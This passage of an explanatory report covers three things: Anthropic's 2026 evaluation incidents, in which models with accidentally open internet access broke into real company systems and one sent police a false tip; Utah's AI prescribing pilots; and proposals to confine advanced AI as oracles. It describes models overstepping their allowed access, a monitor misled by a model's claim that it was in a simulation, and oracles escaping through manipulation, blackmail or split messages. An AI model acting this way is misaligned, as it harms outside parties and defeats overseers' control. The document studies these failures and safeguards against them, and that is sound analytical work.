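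Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, a batch of 10,000 would have about a 35% chance of at least one intrusion. But four of the six runs came from a single test, so the risk was more concentrated than this assumes, and a low average is weak evidence of how dangerous any particular test is.

In the most serious case, a model obtained login credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. Another model affected 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and then got further into that company's infrastructure. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

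The first review also missed an incident. In August, while Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, it found more runs with internet access. One of them contained a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

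The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case on 4 August. Its researchers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute found no resulting harm.

### One layer of protection, which nobody checked

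An outside company, Irregular, built the environments for all four tests in Anthropic's reviews. Anthropic believed the environments had no internet connection, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company checked every connection before the tests began.

This is the sort of mistake Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, because a test with an unwanted open connection still runs normally. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

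Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. To illustrate how much extra layers could help, suppose one test environment in 100 has an open internet connection by mistake. A check before each run that catches 95% of these mistakes would reduce that to one in 2,000. A monitor that stops 90% of the remaining runs before they do harm would reduce it to one in 20,000.

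That multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. Anthropic tested whether several safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New monitors for test environments | Before an action runs | Reliably caught the behaviour |
| Security classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 | During use | Would have blocked all three incidents |
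| Claude Code's auto-mode classifier | Before an action runs | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning | Afterwards | Caught two and missed the Mythos 5 incident |

The last monitor failed because Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same mistaken conclusion. That one mistake defeated two layers of protection. A closed network connection blocks access regardless of what a model or its monitor concludes.

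The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which would have given real-time monitoring plenty of time to work, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after its tests had finished.

### Why "you should not" is safer than "you do not have"

The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. When it reached real systems, that false statement gave it a reason to treat them as part of the exercise. The instructions also did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

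Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A configuration mistake can make the claim about access false, but the instruction applies whether or not the connection is open. Similarly, an electrician told "the power is off" may touch a live wire if somebody forgot the switch, while one told "don't touch the wires" has no reason to touch them.

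The new wording is still only an instructed limit, and Anthropic's later experiments suggest that some models would respond to it differently from others. Researchers edited what the model could see in the recorded runs, then restarted them from various points. When they added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Stronger hints that its surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

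Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents because of these experiments. In July the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had said they believed the systems were simulated. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. It also regretted relying so heavily on the models' statements about what they believed.

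The reruns also weakened July's most hopeful finding. Anthropic had noted that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped once it identified its target as real. In most of the reruns, the model continued the attack, so it may originally have stopped by luck.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so an enforced limit would have protected the three companies whatever was wrong with the models. The limit would also have hidden the models' recklessness from their developer, at least until some other test revealed it.

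### Isolation rules for evaluators

In August Anthropic made isolation the default for security evaluations. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced security safeguards to follow the same rules, and says it follows them itself. The rules do not apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards.

The test must run in a sandbox whose only outside connection goes to the model itself, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to get out. This should happen under close human supervision, with no internet connection, and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model gets out, it should stop and report the weakness.

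Another rule requires testers to confirm that each task can be solved. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents tend to look for other ways to finish, some of which are outside the test. Making sure the task is solvable removes much of the reason to do this without taking away any ability the tester wants to measure.

During the test, a monitor given a description of the permitted targets and actions should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. It should end the run and alert a person if the model goes beyond what is permitted.

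The August rules left room for exceptions because some evaluations need the internet. For those, Anthropic planned to work out with outside testers whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that went wrong. Sophos, a security company, similarly recommends that anyone using autonomous agents assume an agent can reach the whole internet until they have shown that its containment prevents this.

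### The October cut-off

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions, this time on ordinary websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier intrusions. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

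Although the impact was minimal, Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that one model sent the police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder. Even if detectives dismissed the tip quickly, someone had to read it, and a more plausible one might have led them to investigate an innocent person.

Anthropic had already disconnected some of its riskiest security evaluations from the internet. It then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring would stop such behaviour. In *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, Сизов (2026) adds that the company considers its alignment training still insufficient for skills such as web search and computer use.

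The wider cut-off makes sense because the October cases involved tasks such as finding information, rather than attempts to break into a fictional target. Anthropic says many of these tasks were ambiguous or impossible. A rule that covered only security tests would have left these agents online.

Impossible tasks are also common enough to cause trouble in training. Earlier in the year, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments it used to train its models, including broken tasks and tasks that rewarded cheating. If even a small share of its evaluations have similar faults, models will encounter some of them before testers find them.

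### What testers lose offline

Search and computer use are difficult to test without the live web. An agent booking a hotel may find that a site's buttons have moved, a form rejects a valid address or a page requires payment. Testers can build copies of such sites or have another language model simulate them, but they can include only the obstacles they think of. Anthropic admits that it had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, which was the situation that caused the trouble.

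An offline test could miss problems like the unintended actions on real websites. But Anthropic did not find those actions promptly even with live access. It found them in a review that began in July, after it started looking for this sort of problem. A test on the live web is therefore informative only if somebody examines what the model did.

Models may also behave differently in a simulation. Anthropic simulated parts of the Mythos 5 incident and tested several models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The figures might therefore overstate how often these models would cause harm on the real internet, and Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions from them.

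Research at OpenAI also found that tests can make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions for the correct purpose and an incorrect one.

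Hsu and Arnesen did not compare online with offline tests, so their results bear only indirectly on Anthropic's decision. The results suggest that a disconnected test can still be useful if the model understands what it has to do, and that a strange or broken imitation could produce false alarms as well as false reassurance.

The error could be large. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines the company's published figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. In 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, investigators found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, and such an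 estimate matters more when every internal test runs offline. Anthropic acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

The live web can also spoil a test. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic reported in a March engineering post that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, and found the answers online, so its score no longer measured research skill alone. A fixed set of stored pages would prevent this and let testers give two models exactly the same task months apart.

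Live tests would not find every rare problem, even with careful review. If an agent misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of catching it. Over a million customer tasks, the problem would occur about 100 times. Whether tests run online or offline, developers therefore have to monitor real use to catch some of what testers miss. But customers then bear part of the risk from problems that the tests were supposed to find.

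The cut-off seems justified as a temporary measure. A test can damage the websites of outsiders who never agreed to take part, and Anthropic could not yet show that it would stop such a test in time. The case for the cut-off gets weaker the longer it lasts, because Anthropic sells agents that search the web and operate computers, and it needs to know how they behave online.

### Pauses, reassigned staff and critics

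Anthropic also paused outside security evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own, while it added monitors and stronger isolation. Both had resumed by the end of August. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. Most of this training had restarted by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending a manual review or a better monitor.

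In April, before it knew of the incidents, Anthropic had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers switched to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its systems. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations during this work, especially those run by outside companies. It had concentrated on protecting its own systems, but the tests endangered systems that belonged to others.

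Some critics doubt that the pauses matter much. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* accuses the leading laboratories of paying "lip service" to an industry-wide slowdown while continuing to train and release models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) likewise notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is stopping. The pauses were real but short, and Anthropic presented them as time to fix particular faults, so they are weak evidence of whether it would accept a long delay.

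Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* compares the tests to removing a car's seat belt to find out how fast it can go, which is acceptable only if the track has no exit onto a public road. Isolation matters more in a capability test than in ordinary use because released models have other safeguards that could stop an attack, and the test deliberately removes them.

Most of the public detail about the incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how serious they appear. In September it agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was also getting access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. An outside team with that much access could check whether the isolation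 works, which nobody had done properly before July.

### Turning access back on

Anthropic does not appear to have announced by early December that it had restored live internet access for its internal evaluations. It will do so only after confirming that its safeguards and monitoring can stop the behaviour, but it has not published a threshold for this. Even if a monitor caught all of 100 planted attempts to go beyond a test's bounds, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%.

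Planted attempts in an offline copy also cannot show how well a monitor will handle the variety of the real web, so Anthropic will eventually have to run some tests online. It could start with websites whose owners have agreed to take part, with a person watching each run, and add more sites as the monitor proves reliable, much as Waymo opened one kind of road at a time. A mistake would then affect people who had accepted the risk, and testers would again see how the agents behave on real websites.

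## An AI prescriber with a short list of drugs

Anthropic has published no threshold for putting its tests back online, but Utah's regulators publish agreements that specify which drugs an AI system may prescribe and when doctors can start checking it less often. Since January 2026, a system from the company Doctronic has handled prescription renewals for nearly 200 common medicines, mostly for chronic conditions. In October, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI can start patients on acne treatments, but only ones applied to the skin.

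### How Utah waives its rules

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe medicine. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can set such rules aside for one company at a time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the profession also has to sign each agreement. For medicine, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing. A first agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can end it at any time.

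Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The state promises not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. In return, Doctronic must keep to an attached list of drugs, follow its safety plan and report every month.

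Each prescription goes out under a licensed physician's name. The company must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself, and injured patients can still sue, so the company has a financial reason to prevent harm. The physician has less at stake, because Doctronic's agreement waives some rules on unprofessional conduct for a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber. The AI office nonetheless says its agreements do not change physicians' licensing standards.

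### Renewing a prescription

A patient first proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the name, drug and dose. Doctronic then checks the prescription with Surescripts, a network that carries American prescription records. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.

The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests. It can then approve a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the price as $4.

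Some of these drugs are riskier than others. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* counts 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The agreement also lists the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding. The state has since removed butalbital, a headache drug that can be habit-forming, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them.

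### Nolla's three stages

Nolla treats only adults, who verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the service does not offer oral medicines or cover severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Supervision loosens as the number of patients grows.

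| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | Every prescription, after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician |

Sources differ on how physicians review the prescriptions. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes a company blog post, according to which two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage and a physician checks 10% of prescriptions each month in the third. ASCO AI in Oncology describes approval by one physician in the first stage and review of a weekly sample in the third.

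To move up a stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The pilot began on 5 October, so the third stage cannot start before 28 December. Waymo opened its service to new kinds of road in a similar way, but Nolla has to meet targets it has published.

### What 100 cases can show

Suppose the AI makes a mistake in a share p of cases and the reviewers notice every one. The probability of seeing no mistakes in n cases is

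(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Cases reviewed, with no mistakes | The true error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

Even if the AI made no mistakes in the first stage, its true error rate could therefore still be about 3%, or 300 mistakes in 10,000 patients. Nolla's target also doesn't require perfection. If physicians disagreed with the AI in 5 of the first 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be about 10%. Some of those disagreements would be harmless, since two dermatologists may choose different creams for the same patient.

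The requirement of no serious adverse events is stricter, but it reveals little about rare ones. If treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 90% chance that none of the first 100 patients would be seriously harmed, and about a 61% chance that none of the first 500 would be.

Reviewers also miss mistakes. If one physician notices only half of them, a clean record in 100 cases is consistent with an error rate of about 6%. A second physician who independently notices half would bring that down to about 4%, so it matters which account of Nolla's first stage is right. But two physicians looking at the same photographs would probably miss some of the same mistakes.

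In the third stage, most prescriptions get no review. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 a month and a physician checks 100. A fault that affects ten patients a month has about a 65% chance of appearing in that month's sample. A fault that affects one patient a month has a 10% chance of appearing in a given month's sample and about a 72% chance of appearing at least once in a year. Reviewing every reported side effect helps catch harm that patients notice, but not a disease that nobody has spotted.

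Doctronic's original plan had physicians approve renewals for the first 250 patients, review the next 1,000 afterwards, and then check 5–10% each month. With 191 drugs, 250 patients is an average of 1.3 per drug. If blood thinners made up 4% of renewals, physicians would have checked about ten blood thinner renewals before the AI could send them to pharmacies by itself. Even if all ten were correct, they would be little evidence that the AI renews blood thinners safely.

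Utah has since tightened this rule. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 renewals before it can advance, and the AI office must still approve the move. The published list has at least nine classes of drug. If those are the groups, physicians will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. This is a considerable improvement because a good record with cholesterol pills no longer counts as evidence about blood thinners.

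### Why a list of mild drugs helps

In the cost-benefit test, limiting the AI to mild drugs mainly reduces the harm from each mistake, not the number of mistakes. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's treatment recommendations in real cases. If the rest were all wrong, up to 20 of the first 500 patients would get the wrong treatment. A wrong cream usually means irritated skin or a few months without improvement. The same error rate would be alarming for isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

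A wrong diagnosis can also lead to the right treatment. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study is weak evidence about the pilot, because the company's founders helped write it and urgent care differs from renewing prescriptions, but it does show how often different diagnoses lead to the same advice.

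Like an office agent's list of tools, a drug list can block an opioid prescription even if a patient talks the AI into writing one, but only if separate software enforces the list. Nolla says its system cannot write open-ended prescriptions, which suggests this kind of limit. Doctronic's agreement forbids renewing unlisted drugs but does not specify a separate program to block those renewals.

The security terms in Doctronic's agreement cover ordinary precautions, such as keeping test systems apart from live ones and checking that nobody has altered the software. They do not require anyone to test the AI by trying to trick it through its chat or with a doctored photograph, which is a significant omission because the system takes its evidence from the person who wants the drug. The Surescripts check should help, because a patient cannot easily edit those records. The AI office says outside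 evaluators will also examine the technology in new proposals.

### What the list leaves open

A short list limits which drugs the AI can prescribe, but the AI can still miss a serious condition. Some skin cancers look like a pimple that will not heal, and acne can be a sign of a hormonal disorder. A patient who gets a harmless cream in either case may put off seeing a doctor. Nolla hopes to give dermatologists more time for patients at risk of skin cancer, which will work only if its AI recognises those patients and refers them.

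Patients may also give false answers, deliberately or not. Someone requesting an acne cream could say she isn't pregnant because she doesn't know yet, and doctors avoid some of these creams in pregnancy. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a similar objection to Doctronic's system, which, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a drug that lowers it. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so an honest patient may report that the drug is working when it isn't.

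Other patients need something the AI cannot prescribe, such as a stronger drug for severe acne, which can leave permanent scars, or a larger dose for blood pressure that is still too high. These patients have to see a clinician, as they would have without the pilot, so they lose little if the AI refers them promptly. They are worse off if it keeps them on a weak treatment.

### The medical board's objection

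In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without it may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused a day later, mainly because a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). This is a good answer for the first stage, when the AI only makes suggestions, but it does not address what happens once the AI sends renewals itself, although the state also pointed out that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals.

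Doctronic's proposal offers another reply to the board, arguing that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is the usual standard, an AI that asks eight sets of questions could be more careful than the practice it replaces. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should need access to the patient's health record from their regular doctor. It compared the benefits of the record with the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription.

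Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told ASCO AI in Oncology that people are right to worry about medical AI "that nobody can control" and that this programme is the opposite. Fadul is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, so the state should check the team's agreement rates itself. The AI office says it verifies companies' key figures.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The AI office replies in general terms that its agreements cover only state law and leave the federal agency's authority intact, but it does not say whether Nolla's system needs clearance.

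### Results so far

The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that reviewers compared the renewal AI's decisions with those of supervising clinicians and rated the reported incidents from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". This is mildly reassuring, but severity ratings don't give an error rate without the number of renewals, and physicians were checking the AI's decisions before any mistakes could hurt anybody.

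That checking also limits the benefit. Doctronic told Fortune (2026) in January that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. In late April the pilot was still in its first stage, where each renewal takes some of the physician time the AI is supposed to save.

The larger potential benefit is that fewer patients would run out of medicine. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. If the pilot prevented even a few of these, that could justify some mistakes. But its benchmarks cover agreement with physicians, referrals, technical success, speed and customer satisfaction, not whether patients miss fewer doses. The pilot could therefore meet all its targets without showing that it improves anyone's health.

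### Who can lengthen the list

Neither company can add a drug by itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla or the office's director to propose a change, but Nolla, the office and the licensing division must all sign it. The medical board can only advise, and it now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals.

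Doctronic's founders hope to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk cases. The AI office says it demands more evidence when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. That principle is sensible, but the office does not appear to have published figures for how much evidence a new drug needs. Doctronic's agreement likewise lists the rates to measure but sets no thresholds for them.

Going roughly by the sample-size formula, a hundred clean cases may be enough to add another mild cream. If regulators want to be confident that the AI makes serious errors with a blood thinner in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, they need about 3,000 clean cases with that drug, 12 times the number Utah now requires for a whole group.

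## Proposals for advanced AI that answers but does not act

Some researchers have proposed limiting future AI that might be far more capable than people to answering questions. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines this kind of system, called an oracle. The idea is attractive because nobody yet knows how to reliably give a very capable system good aims. An oracle with bad aims would have no robots, bank accounts or network connection to pursue them with.

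An oracle, which only answers questions, can still change the world through what people do with its answers. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, cite the 2012 paper for more alarming possibilities. An oracle might win its release by feigning benevolence, by bribery or blackmail, or through answers whose side effects eventually lead somebody to free it. They also mention informal games in which one person played an oracle and tried to persuade another, its supervisor, to let it out. The "oracles" succeeded surprisingly often. This is weak evidence about real supervisors, because supervisors in a game have little to lose, but an advanced AI might also be more persuasive than the human players.

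### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately model a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would get it released, and release brings the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would choose such an answer. They propose two designs that they argue would be safe even in this case.

One is the counterfactual oracle, whose reward depends only on answers that nobody reads. Suppose an investor asks for a company's profit next year. Once the oracle has produced a forecast, a random draw decides what happens to it. Usually the software ends the oracle's run with a reward of zero and then shows the investor the forecast. Occasionally it hides the forecast from everyone, waits for the real profit and scores the oracle on its accuracy. A suitable reward is

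R = −I × (F − o)²

where F is the real profit, o is the forecast, and I is 1 if the software hid the forecast and 0 if it did not. The average of (F − o)² is smallest when o equals the average of F. The oracle therefore does best by giving the expected profit in a world where nobody sees the forecast. Manipulating the investor gains it nothing, because its run is over before the investor reads anything.

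Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would earn 6 with no published forecast, the counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best by forecasting 10.5, because publishing that forecast would raise the profit to exactly 10.5, which is 75% more than the company would otherwise have earned.

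The counterfactual oracle gives up this accuracy. In the experiment, its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For the most profitable company, which would earn 25 without a forecast, the published figure would be 7.5 too low. Such errors matter little when people want a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that somebody who asks about future risks wants a prediction that stops being true once people act on it. For example, an emergency planner wants to know how many people a flood would kill if nobody got a warning. A driver choosing a route has less use for a traffic forecast that ignores how other drivers respond to it.

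The oracle also learns only from hidden answers. If the software hides 1% of them, collecting 1,000 training examples takes about 100,000 questions, and users lose 1,000 answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that avoids this loss by hiding answers only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning. The variant's answers depend on how well the AI has modelled that world, which never occurs.

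The design suits only questions that software can score without a person reading the answer. Asking whether a new medical treatment works, for example, is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. When an answer is hidden, staff must not ask another oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict what happens after people read the second one's answer. The scoring system also has to resist tampering. Even if all this works, the design only removes the oracle's incentive to manipulate people, and an honest answer about how to make a poison would still be dangerous.

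### Choosing from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that people have judged safe, and people always see its choice. Choosing one of n options releases at most log₂ n bits, which is one bit for a yes-or-no answer and about 10 for a choice among 1,000 options. Over k questions, the total is at most k × log₂ n bits.

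| Options per answer | Bits per answer | Bits after 100 answers | Answers needed to spell out a 500-character message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 32 | 5 | 500 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 997 | 402 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1,993 | 201 |

The last column is calculated at 8 bits per character, which compression would lower. A company that asked 50 questions a day, each with 1,000 possible answers, would receive enough information for the whole message in just over eight days.

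Answers that are safe individually can be dangerous together. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the rest. If they can check the first half and reward that oracle before they start the other, there is no problem. If they can check only the complete answer, both oracles would gain from a message that gets them released, and each could supply half of it. For the same reason, a single oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer, so that it gains nothing by spreading a message over many answers.

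However, the number of bits in an answer does not measure the harm it can do. A yes or no to a general who asks whether to launch a missile is only one bit. Some short answers can also come true because people act on them. If an oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy that share and push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions for which publishing the answer does not change which answer is best.

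If an oracle can only choose from a short list of answers, people can judge its choice after reading it, even subjectively. To choose among research projects, for example, they could fund the oracle's pick and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick did than the random one. The counterfactual oracle can give much longer answers, but only if software can score them, so it could answer this question only if software could measure a project's success. Neither design could do most of the work that companies now give to agents.

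### Tool AI and the plan to stop being a tool

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a less restricted system called "tool AI". It would calculate and recommend, much as Google Maps suggests a route, and a person would decide whether to follow the advice. Because it could produce long, detailed plans, it would be far more useful than an oracle limited to a short list of answers. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that agents would outcompete tools, while Armstrong argued that a tool might recommend that it be turned into an agent.

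In the blog post *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong imagines a person asking a tool AI for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they control. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anyone else available. For almost any goal, the best plan could therefore be to let the AI pursue it directly. The plan might do this implicitly, by having the software copied into another system or by leading the user to consult the tool so often and follow it so faithfully that the tool is in effect acting.

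Whether this follows depends on how the tool searches for plans and ranks them. Suppose a shopkeeper asks planning software how to cut the cost of unsold stock. Hiring a consultant has a 60% chance of working, and letting the software control the ordering has an 80% chance. If the software ranks plans only by their chance of success, it will recommend giving itself control, even though it has no desire for control. If it subtracts 30 points from any plan that gives software control, that plan scores 50 and the consultant ranks first. Google Maps never suggests driving the car itself because it searches only for routes.

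One commenter on Armstrong's post thought that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carries on afterwards. Another replied, correctly, that stopping after suggesting a plan does not restrict what the plan contains. Restricting plans is also harder than it looks. A commenter imagined a machine told to solve a problem as cheaply as possible, which sells one of its own modules on eBay because that problem does not require it. The plan meets the request but does not account for what the owner will need later. A penalty on plans that give software control has a similar weakness, because it works only if the tool recognises such plans. The tool might miss a plan to hire a contractor who later installs the software.

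Armstrong adds that a tool might conceal such a step, depending on the preferences its developers gave it. A tool rewarded when users adopt its plans would have a reason to hide a step that users dislike, while a tool rewarded for accurate estimates would not.

The argument therefore holds for a planner that searches without restriction, but not for every tool. A person must still carry out the plan, and could refuse if they understood it. But another commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This is probably the more serious problem, because people could do this even if the tool never suggested it.

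### Scientist AI

Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed an oracle would have bad motives and tried to make them harmless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes training an oracle, called Scientist AI, that never acquires motives. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to build it.

The 2025 paper argues that an AI has to have three properties before people could lose control of it: intelligence, some means of acting, and goals, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI is supposed to keep the intelligence, have no goals, and act only by giving probabilities. A world model would propose theories that could explain the data. An inference machine would then estimate the probability that an answer is true by averaging over those theories:

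P(answer | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory)

A theory gets more weight if it fits the data and if it is simple. Each extra bit needed to describe it halves its starting weight. Suppose a theory with 70% of the weight gives a drug a 0.1% chance of causing liver damage, and a theory with the other 30% gives it a 20% chance. The weighted average is about 6%. A system that relied only on the leading theory would report 0.1%, and a regulator might approve the drug.

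Developers would also relabel the training data to separate facts from things that people have said. For example, "Somebody wrote that the Earth is flat" is a fact, although the Earth is not flat. The system would have to explain why somebody wrote it, which includes estimating whether the claim is true. An ordinary language model instead learns to continue the text, so it may pick up the writer's aims and mistakes. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares his system to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

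Finally, training would never reward an answer for its effects. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazilian team footballer who has to predict the team's World Cup results. The footballer could predict a defeat and then play badly to make it happen. A system that learns only from a fixed set of past data is not rewarded for influencing outcomes in this way. The counterfactual oracle removes the same incentive by hiding answers, which Scientist AI would not need to do.

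People could still ask such an AI for dangerous information, so separate software would check each answer before releasing it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% chance. The software then has the predictor estimate the probability of harm from releasing that figure and from releasing nothing. The estimate for releasing the figure is 30%, so the software withholds it. LawZero's first planned product would apply this sort of check to the actions of other companies' agents.

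### What the safety case covers

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published a mathematical argument that training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor. Their main result has the form

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

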